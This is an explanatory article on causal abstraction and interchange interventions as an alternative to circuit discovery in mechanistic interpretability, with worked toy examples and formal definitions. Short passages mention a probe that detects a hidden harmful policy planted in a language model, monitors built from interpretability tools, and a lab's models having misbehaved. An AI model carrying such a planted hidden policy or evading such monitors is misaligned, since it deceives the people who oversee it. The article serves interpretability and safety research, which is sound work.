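# Causal abstraction and interventions as an alternative to circuit discovery

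## What does it mean to confirm what a network computes?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small, readable algorithm correctly describes what a larger system computes. In AI research, the larger system is usually a neural network. Researchers apply the theory by changing values inside a running network and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

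Such methods are needed because nobody writes down the algorithm that a trained network follows. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. A network can pass every test its makers devise while they remain unable to explain how it does so.

### Activations, layers and sites

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector at each position. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer,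 the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A site is a place where a researcher can read or change activations, such as the residual stream after layer 5 at the third token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in several experiments below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual-stream vectors hold 768 numbers. A six-token input such as "4+7+2=" therefore has 72 residual-stream sites and about 55,000 activations, not counting the values inside the heads and MLPs.

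### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. Inputs have no rule; the user supplies them. Here is a causal model that adds three numbers a, b and c in two steps:

- S = a + b
- output = S + c

With inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. Setting S to 6 therefore gives an output of 6 + 3 = 9, while a and b stay at 1 and 2. If we had only observed that S was 6, we would infer that a and b added up to 6, whereas setting S to 6 shows how S affects the output whatever a and b are.

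A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose rules are the arithmetic of its layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) states that a network's computation graph is by definition its full causal graph. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". Anyone with access to the weights can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and run the rest of the computation again. By contrast, a researcher who studies a disease or an economy can seldom change one factor while holding the rest fixed, and unmeasured factors may lie behind any pattern in the data.

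According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, one can already explain a network's output by walking through the mathematical operations that produced it. That explanation is complete, but it is little help in deciding whether the network is safe to deploy. For that, people need a description that has few variables and is still true of the network.

### One behaviour, several algorithms

Suppose a network adds a, b and c correctly on every input. It might compute a+b first and then add c, start with b+c or a+c, or combine all three numbers at once. These algorithms all give the same outputs, so testing the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) remark in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add steps that do nothing.

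Interventions can distinguish between the candidates. Geiger and colleagues, who use the three-number adder as their motivating example, run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy the activations at one site from the source run into the base run. If the site carries a+b, and the rest of the network uses it as a+b, the output should be the source's a+b plus the base's c. If the base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (2, 4, 7), which sums to 13, each hypothesis about the site predicts a different output.

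| What the network uses the site for | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| a+b | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| a+c | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| b+c | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| the complete sum | 13 |

With some inputs, a swap can succeed by coincidence. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which the a+b hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A site that carried b+c would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. Their criterion therefore requires agreement on every pair of inputs.

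Pîslar and colleagues ran the experiment on a real network, GPT-2 small. They trained it further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used interventions to test which sums its layers carried. Up to layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, a+b predicted the results of the swaps better than b+c or a+c did, though only part of the time. This is probably because GPT-2 can use a when it processes b, but not c, which comes later in the text.

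### Decoding a value and using it

An easier way to look for a+b is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations at a site as input and predicts some value from them. If it predicts a+b accurately on new inputs, the site contains enough information to recover a+b. But the network may not use that information, and Geiger and colleagues construct one that does not. Its hidden layer has three units, which compute a+b, a+b+c and c. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers a+b perfectly. But copying that unit's value from the run on (2, 4, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, whereas an algorithm that relied on a+b would have produced 9.

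The same gap appears in trained networks. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases, which a correct solution has to compute as an intermediate step. Using probes, they found it at nearly every site they tried, but using interventions, they identified only a few sites where it affected the answer.

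More recent work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, shows that probes can mislead in both directions about which sites affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count from them, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a site has no effect. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with the features that most affect the model's own true-or-false answer. Many of the probe's features appeared to carry information about the answer without influencing it, while a smaller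 set influenced both the probe and the model.

Barez and colleagues still recommend probes for generating hypotheses that an intervention can then test, and for detection, where only the presence of information matters. They cite a probe that detects a hidden harmful policy researchers had planted in a language model. The probe ranked inputs that trigger the policy above harmless ones more than 99% of the time, and it could do this whether or not the model relied on the direction the probe had found.

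An intervention provides stronger evidence when the researcher predicted the exact output beforehand. If a swap only changes the output somehow, then something at the site affects the output, but it could be the value of interest or an intermediate signal passing through. If the output changes to exactly 9, as predicted, and matches the prediction on many other pairs, far fewer explanations remain in which the site does not carry a+b.

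### Activation patching and ablation

Language model researchers usually call this copying of activations between runs activation patching. In work on causal abstraction, it is called interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activations at one layer and token position with the saved ones, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where information about the landmark affects the scores.

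The source prompt determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts name different landmarks but share the same language and sentence form, so a swap between them isolates the landmark. If the source were an Italian translation, the swap would locate where the model represents the text's language. A swap between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country would locate the part of the model that selects which fact to retrieve.

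Ablation removes information without replacing it with a chosen alternative. Zero ablation sets the activations at a site to 0, and mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*, arguing that 0 is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may depend on an activation's usual level. Averaging erases what varies between inputs, such as which name a sentence contains, and preserves what they have in common, such as the fact that a name appears there. Ablation shows less precisely than patching what information a site carries. If ablating a site spoils the answer about the Colosseum, the site may have carried the landmark, the language, or the fact that the sentence is about a location.

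### Circuits, and two ways to proceed

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for such a subset, by hand or by algorithm. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports that the task researchers have used most often for this search is indirect-object identification. Wang and colleagues introduced the task with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model should continue this one with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

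To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence that had three unrelated names, and noted which replacements lowered the correct name's score most. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and continued this way towards the input. They found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer later heads' attention away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output. As a check, the team mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and measured how well the model still did the task.

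Other researchers have since automated the search. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a 2023 method, patches a network's connections one at a time and deletes each connection whose patch barely changes the output. The resulting circuits also have gaps. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that on the indirect-object task, hand-built and automated circuits reproduced at least 97.3% of GPT-2 small's correct answers under mean ablation but at most 41.7% of its errors.

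Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads involved, then worked out what each group does by studying what its heads attended to and wrote. A researcher can also begin with the algorithm. The name-dropping procedure has a variable for the repeated name, and its value in the example is "John". In the source sentence "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", its value is "Mary". If the researcher copies that value into the base run, the procedure drops "Mary" from the pair Mary and John, which leaves "John". Swapping at a site that carried the finished answer would instead produce "Tom", and swapping at a site that carried nothing relevant would leave "Mary" in place. The researcher can write down the prediction before examining any attention heads, then look for a site where the swap has that effect.

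Geiger and colleagues divide this approach into three stages: stating a causal model as the hypothesis, searching for sites that might correspond to its variables, and verifying the correspondence by intervention. Mueller and colleagues also treat verifying a hypothesis and explaining a behaviour as different goals, with different standards of success. An explanation requires components that people can understand. When researchers test a hypothesis, it already defines each variable, so they mainly need to know whether intervening on the matching part of the network changes its behaviour as predicted.

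## Why test an algorithm directly instead of finding the circuit first?

Circuit discovery requires researchers to search through thousands of connections, then work out what the remaining ones compute. A researcher who proposes an algorithm first can skip much of that search, but needs a good guess to start from.

### How ACDC finds a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC to automate the slowest part of studies like the one on indirect objects. One of its test cases was the greater-than task, which other researchers had already analysed by hand. In this task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17.

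Before running ACDC, the researcher has to choose prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted prompts that do not. In the greater-than task, the first year in each corrupted prompt ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending for the second year is high enough. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the network. At the level of attention heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has 156 components. All later components can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, so the graph needs an edge from every component to every later one, or about 32,000 edges if each head's three inputs are counted separately.

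The pruning then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and save its activations.
2. Start at the output. Pick one edge that leads into it and replace the signal on that edge with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the predictions now differ from those of the intact network. ACDC uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
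4. If the replacement raised the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After trying every edge into the output, move back to the next component and repeat, until the search reaches the input.

When ACDC deletes an edge, that edge carries a corrupted signal for the rest of the search, so each later test runs on a partly pruned network. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

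### Why pruning can miss the smallest circuit

Researchers would like the smallest circuit that still reproduces the behaviour, because circuits with fewer parts are easier to understand. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of this search problem are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons. This means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many versions stay hard when the network has few layers, or when the researcher will accept an approximate answer. These are worst-case results, and the search may be easier in a particular trained network.

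Adolfi and colleagues also identified a kind of circuit that an algorithm can find quickly, the quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal would stop it from doing so, but its other components may be superfluous. ACDC probably guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

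- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output combines all six components with ⊕. The identical pairs cancel and leave x₂, so v₁ alone would be enough. But a search that removes one component at a time can delete only v₆. After that, any single removal changes the output, because deleting one member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled, so the search stops with five components that all look indispensable. A different search might return v₂ and v₄, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) also equals x₂. Neither can be dropped, but computing x₂ from them is a different calculation from copying it.

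Trained networks can also contain backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the remaining name to the output, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Such backups can cause ACDC to keep the wrong head. If ACDC patches the main head first and a backup compensates, the output barely changes, so ACDC deletes the main head's edge. The backup is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit includes the backup, which contributes little on ordinary inputs, but omits the main head. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of the search affected their results.

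### Different tests and prompts give different circuits

Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by ablating the heads outside it, and the circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the measurement with other settings (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024).

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full network did. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues also compared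 the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same settings.

The choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the search drops the edge. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the edge has to stay. Conmy and colleagues had searched using signals from other prompts but judged the results against a circuit based on zero ablation, so ACDC and two rival algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Researchers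 therefore have to decide whether working out token positions is part of the task before they can define the best circuit.

Circuits also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), as cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). That result concerns EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of all edges from gradients and is faster than ACDC. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identifies two sources of this instability in EAP-IG. Circuits shift when researchers draw a new batch of prompts of the same kind, and a better estimator reduces this substantially. They also shift with rephrasing, which appears to be due to the model itself, because different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, a behaviour that people can prompt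 in countless ways may have no single circuit. The different circuits might still compute the same variable, which a researcher could check by taking the source input from one template and the base input from another.

### A circuit leaves open what it computes

Even a small, stable circuit only identifies components and the connections between them. The 68 edges in the greater-than circuit show which components pass signals to which others when GPT-2 small completes the date, but not whether the network compares the two numbers, looks up a stored list of acceptable endings for each starting year, or does something else. Conmy and colleagues treat this as a separate step after the search, in which researchers form hypotheses about what each component does and test them. People still have to do this step when the search is automated.

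Likewise, a circuit for the three-number adder might include every component that handles a, b or c, whether the network computed a+b first or b+c first. A researcher who already has these two candidate algorithms can run the swaps that distinguish them without finding the circuit first.

### Why one swap can test a variable

Suppose a site in the adder carries a+b. Write h(x) for the activations at this site when the input is x. The output depends on h(x) and on whatever reaches the output by routes that bypass the site, so we can write it as g(h(x), x). An interchange intervention computes

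g(h(source), base),

and the hypothesis predicts that this will equal the source's a+b plus the base's c.

The prediction doesn't depend on how the network computed h. The computation may have involved two heads or thirty, including some backups. They all work as usual in the source run, and the swap copies whatever they produced. Running the rest of the network then evaluates g, so the researcher doesn't need to identify the components or connections on either side of the site.

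This protection covers only the computation upstream of the swapped site. If the network has a second copy of a+b elsewhere, that copy still holds the value from the base input after the swap, and the output may not follow the prediction. The site can also be too large. If a researcher replaces the residual stream at every token position after some layer, the output becomes the answer for the source input, whatever the layer represents. A test for a+b works only if c can reach the output by a route the swap doesn't change.

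The researcher still has to find the site. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so trying every residual-stream site in a 12-layer network takes 168 patched runs for each batch of input pairs. By comparison, Khadka (2026) found in *MechRL* that ACDC needed between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs for each of ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, including 11,918 for indirect objects. But the scan may not be enough, because a variable may occupy only part of the vector at a site, and finding that part usually takes additional training.

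The input pairs need care too, as the coincidence with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) showed.

| | Circuit discovery | Direct test of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted prompts, a way to ablate, and a threshold or target size | A hypothesised algorithm, candidate sites, and input pairs on which rival hypotheses disagree |
| What the search covers | Components and connections | Places that might carry a given variable |
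| What comes out | A subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour | How often swaps change the output as predicted |
| What stays open | What the subset computes | How the network computes the variable, and whether an algorithm nobody has proposed fits better |

### What circuit discovery offers

A direct test starts from a prespecified algorithm, so it cannot discover one that nobody specified, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. For example, the procedure that finds the indirect object by dropping the repeated name doesn't include a spare copying mechanism. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they were analyzing the network's components. Similarly, when Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses gendered pronouns, they found that some unexpected token positions mattered.

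A circuit can also show how the model computes a variable. Swaps might confirm that a site carries the repeated name, but they would not reveal that earlier heads detect the repetition and pass a signal to later ones. Anyone who wants to repair or remove a mechanism needs that detail.

In 2026, Anani and colleagues made circuit discovery less sensitive to the choice of prompts. They run an existing discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. With 99.9% confidence, each of these components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to a stated number of prompts. On three GPT-2 small tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. In an image classifier, the neurons that the method excluded from the "digital watch" circuit responded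 mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. The guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, so it may not apply if a researcher rephrases every prompt.

Hadad and colleagues check a proposed circuit by proof instead of sampling. They join the circuit and the network so that both receive the same input, and use verification software to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other. The proof covers every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. In their experiments on vision models, tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by conventional sampling. Anani and colleagues note that relying on exact verifiers limits this approach to small models and simple image datasets.

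To avoid starting each circuit search from scratch, Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, then froze it and applied it to seven new ones. Earlier work had identified the components responsible for six of the seven, and the policy's circuits contained most or all of those components. Training the policy takes about 600,000 runs of the network, and each search with it then takes about 2,500. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared, and Khadka does not claim that the method saves computation overall.

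These methods make the search more likely to return the right parts of the network, but researchers still have to work out what those parts compute. In their language-model experiments, neither Khadka nor Anani and colleagues used a model newer than GPT-2 small.

### Complete accounts have lost priority at two large labs

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be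 a main line of defence.

Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with the merits of circuits. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss what it is doing. The company also needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

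Neither change shows that causal abstraction is the better approach. A tool that translates activations into text does not test a stated algorithm, and a team can give up on a complete account of a network while still using circuits to study particular behaviours. Some researchers are also becoming more hopeful about complete accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, circuits could become much easier to interpret once they are found.

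### Choosing an approach, and combining them

The best approach usually depends on the question. "Does the model keep track of the repeated name?" already specifies a variable, the repeated name, so a direct test can answer it. If a model starts to misbehave and nobody knows why, there may be no algorithm worth testing yet, and searching through the model's components might suggest one.

Many projects could use both methods. A rough circuit can narrow the list of sites to test. If ACDC keeps only a few heads at the token where a name recurs, for example, the researcher can look for the repeated-name variable there first. Once swaps have located a variable, circuit discovery can look for the components that produce the activations at that site, instead of those that produce the network's final output. This is a smaller problem than explaining the whole behaviour. Failed swaps can also guide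 the search. For example, if swaps succeed with one sentence template and fail with another, that would suggest that the network handles the second template differently.

Either approach can produce a convincing but spurious explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

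## When does a network count as carrying out an algorithm?

A network's state is a list of thousands of activations, while the adding algorithm's state is five numbers: a, b, c, S and the output. Anyone who claims that the two match has to decide which activations correspond to S, which activation values mean that S is 3, and which change to the network amounts to setting S to 6. Causal abstraction makes these decisions part of its definition of a match.

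### Two translations that have to agree

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) states the definition in a form suited to neural networks, using two translations. The first, τ (tau), takes the complete state of the network and returns the value of every variable in the algorithm. The second, ω (omega), takes an intervention on the network and returns the matching intervention on the algorithm.

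Let run(N, i) be the complete list of values that the network N computes under intervention i, and let run(A, j) be the same for the algorithm A under intervention j. Then A is an abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i)).

On the left side of the equation, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention and applies it to the algorithm. Both sides must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, so the network and algorithm must agree on ordinary inputs too.

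A toy network with three hidden units shows how this works:

- h₁ = a + 2b
- h₂ = −b
- h₃ = c
- output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The network adds correctly, because a + 2b − b + c = a + b + c. To compare it with the algorithm S = a + b, output = S + c, let τ set S = h₁ + h₂ and leave the inputs and output unchanged. Let ω translate the intervention "set h₁ to p and h₂ to q" into "set S to p + q".

On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 5, −2 and 3. If we set h₁ to 10 and h₂ to −4, the network outputs 10 − 4 + 3 = 9, and τ maps the new hidden values to S = 6. Setting S to 6 in the algorithm also gives 6 + 3 = 9. The two outputs match whatever values p and q we give h₁ and h₂, because both equal p + q + c.

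Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm. If we set h₁ to 10 and leave h₂ alone, h₁ + h₂ becomes 10 − b, which still varies with the input. No single value of S corresponds to this sum, so ω is not defined for this intervention.

The toy network also shows that the definition does not require the hidden units to have merged a and b. h₁ and h₂ still determine both numbers, since b is −h₂ and a is h₁ + 2h₂, and the addition happens only at the output. The network counts as carrying out the algorithm because everything after h₁ and h₂ depends on them only through their sum. To find out whether the addition has already happened at a site, a researcher needs to test a more detailed algorithm, with separate variables for a and b, and see whether one of them can change there while the other stays fixed.

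### One part of the network for each variable

The definition so far lets τ use any activations. In a network that adds correctly, τ could compute S as the output minus c, and this would give the right value on every ordinary input even if nothing inside the network represented a+b.

Constructive abstraction rules this out. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate, non-overlapping part of the network. Activations that belong to no variable go into a leftover part, which plays no role in the comparison. Each variable's value depends only on its own part, and ω is defined only for interventions that set whole parts. In the toy network, S gets h₁ and h₂, and h₃ is left over.

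Geiger and colleagues show that every such alignment combines three operations:

- ignoring some of the network's variables, such as h₃
- merging several variables into one, as when h₁ and h₂ become a pair
- merging values, as when all pairs with the same sum count as the same value of S

Merging values can go wrong if the merged values have different effects. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) recounts a medical example in which experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol both raised and lowered the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently. Two patients can have the same total but different mixtures, so no rule can predict the effect of setting the total to a given level.

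Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with an example that has the same problem. Their network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three units. On (3, 5), the units hold 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third unit, merge the other two, and keep only the information about which number is larger. The result is a simple algorithm that compares the numbers and outputs the larger one.

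This algorithm gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but it stops matching the network when we swap in values from another run. On (9, 1), the first two units hold 8 and 0. If we copy those values into the run on (3, 5), the network outputs (8 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8. The same swap sets the algorithm's variable to "x₁ is larger", so the algorithm outputs 3. The network uses the size of the difference, which the merged variable does not store. An algorithm that stores the difference D = |x₁ − x₂| and outputs (x₁ + x₂ + D) / 2 correctly predicts 8.

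### Where the definition comes from

The requirement that the two routes agree comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017), as does the cholesterol example. Rubenstein and colleagues wanted to know when two causal models with different levels of detail can both be true of the same system, and they called this relation an exact transformation. They required only that some suitable ω exist, whereas the 2025 definition concerns a particular τ and ω.

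Beckers and Halpern followed in 2019 with a series of increasingly strict definitions, including constructive abstraction, which lumps small variables together into larger ones. That idea goes back at least to Simon and Ando in 1961. Beckers and Halpern made it precise and gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions. With Eberhardt, they later developed an approximate version, which measures how far apart the two routes can end up in the worst case.

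In 2021, Geiger and colleagues devised a way to test experimentally for constructive abstraction in neural networks. Their main addition was to test the relation with interchange interventions, so nobody had to write down τ for a trained network.

Zhang writes that in 2023 Massidda and colleagues extended the range of interventions to include those that affect only some of the variables in a merged group. They allowed an intervention to replace a variable's rule with another rule instead of a constant. For example, setting only h₁ to 10 in the toy network replaces S = a + b with S = 10 − b.

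The 2025 paper goes further by letting the new rule depend on the old one. Geiger and colleagues needed this because networks often spread several variables over the same neurons, so dividing the neurons into separate groups would not isolate any of the variables. Their version rewrites the activations in new coordinates and assigns each variable its own coordinates, which researchers usually have to learn from data. The paper also defines graded versions of the relation and describes many other interpretability methods in the same terms.

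### Interchange interventions and IIA

We could write τ by hand for the toy network because we knew what each unit computes. For a trained network, we can instead run the network and the algorithm on the same source input and copy the matching values from both runs.

Write h(s) for the activations at a site when the input is s, and S(s) for the algorithm's value of S on the same input. N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's output on base input b after the swap, and A(b; S ← S(s)) is the algorithm's. A pair of inputs passes the test if

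N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; S ← S(s)).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. For n pairs,

IIA = (1/n) Σₖ 1[N(bₖ; h ← h(sₖ)) = A(bₖ; S ← S(sₖ))],

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it does not. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is simply how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The experiment implicitly defines τ by taking the activations h(s) to stand for the value S(s). This definition fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable. Suppose a researcher believes that a site holds a, but it holds a+b. The inputs (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 3) both produce 5 there, so τ would have to map 5 to both a = 1 and a = 2. This is impossible, so the hypothesis fails.

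An algorithm with several intermediate variables can take a separate source input for each. Geiger and colleagues work through a task with four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". But if we replace the base input's result for the second pair with the source input's result, both pairs count as matching and the algorithm outputs "true". To pass this test, a network must also output "true" after the corresponding replacement, even though it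 outputs "false" on each input alone.

There are only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could test a small network exhaustively. They set its weights by hand so that it would follow the algorithm. In the tests, the network matched the algorithm on all 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and on all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

### Choosing pairs on which rival algorithms disagree

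For larger tasks, researchers can test only some of the pairs, and they may learn very little from a badly chosen one. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the adder's output after the swap is 12 whether the site carries a+b, b+c or a+c. An output of 12 rules out an unused site, which would give 6, and a site carrying the complete sum, which would give 15. But it doesn't show which two numbers the network added first.

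The two predictions tie here because each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number. In general, if the source numbers exceed the base numbers by dₐ, d_b and d_c, swapping a+b changes the output by dₐ + d_b, and swapping b+c changes it by d_b + d_c. The predictions are therefore equal whenever dₐ = d_c.

| Source input | Differences from (1, 2, 3) | a+b | b+c | a+c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
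| (4, 5, 6) | 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 3, 3, 4 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (2, 4, 7) | 1, 2, 4 | 9 | 12 | 11 |

Changing the 6 to a 7 separates a+b from b+c, but b+c and a+c still tie. To separate all three sums, the three differences must all be distinct.

With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, a+b and b+c give the same prediction for only about 7% of pairs. Coincidences are much more common when a task has few possible answers. In the shape task, a swap at a site that has no effect on the output leaves the network's answer unchanged. The algorithm also predicts no change whenever the second pair matches in both the base and the source, or in neither. With random shapes, that happens 5 times in 9, so a useless site would have an IIA of about 56%.

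In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on impactful pairs, for which the swap changes the algorithm's own output. A site with no effect scores zero on these pairs. But an impactful pair may still fail to separate the three sums. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), all three predict that the output changes from 6 to 12. To show that the network uses one algorithm and not another, a researcher has to write down both, work out what each predicts for every candidate pair, and include enough pairs for which the predictions differ.

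### What the experiments leave out

These experiments usually test less than the formal equation requires, partly because swaps use only activations that some real input produces. If the adder takes whole numbers from 1 to 10, it has 1,000 possible inputs, so a site can hold at most 1,000 different sets of activations. In the toy network, setting h₁ to 6 and h₂ to 0 should also mean S = 6, but no swap can produce that pair of activations because b is never 0.

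Beckers and Halpern required τ to give a meaning to every possible set of activations. Geiger and colleagues let τ be undefined for activations that no input produces. This makes the relation easier to satisfy and arguably more relevant, since the network never reaches those states by itself. It also means that swapping activations between runs can miss ways of controlling a network. If some activations are the same on every input, swapping them does nothing, but setting them to a new value might steer the output. Geiger and colleagues point out that such steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

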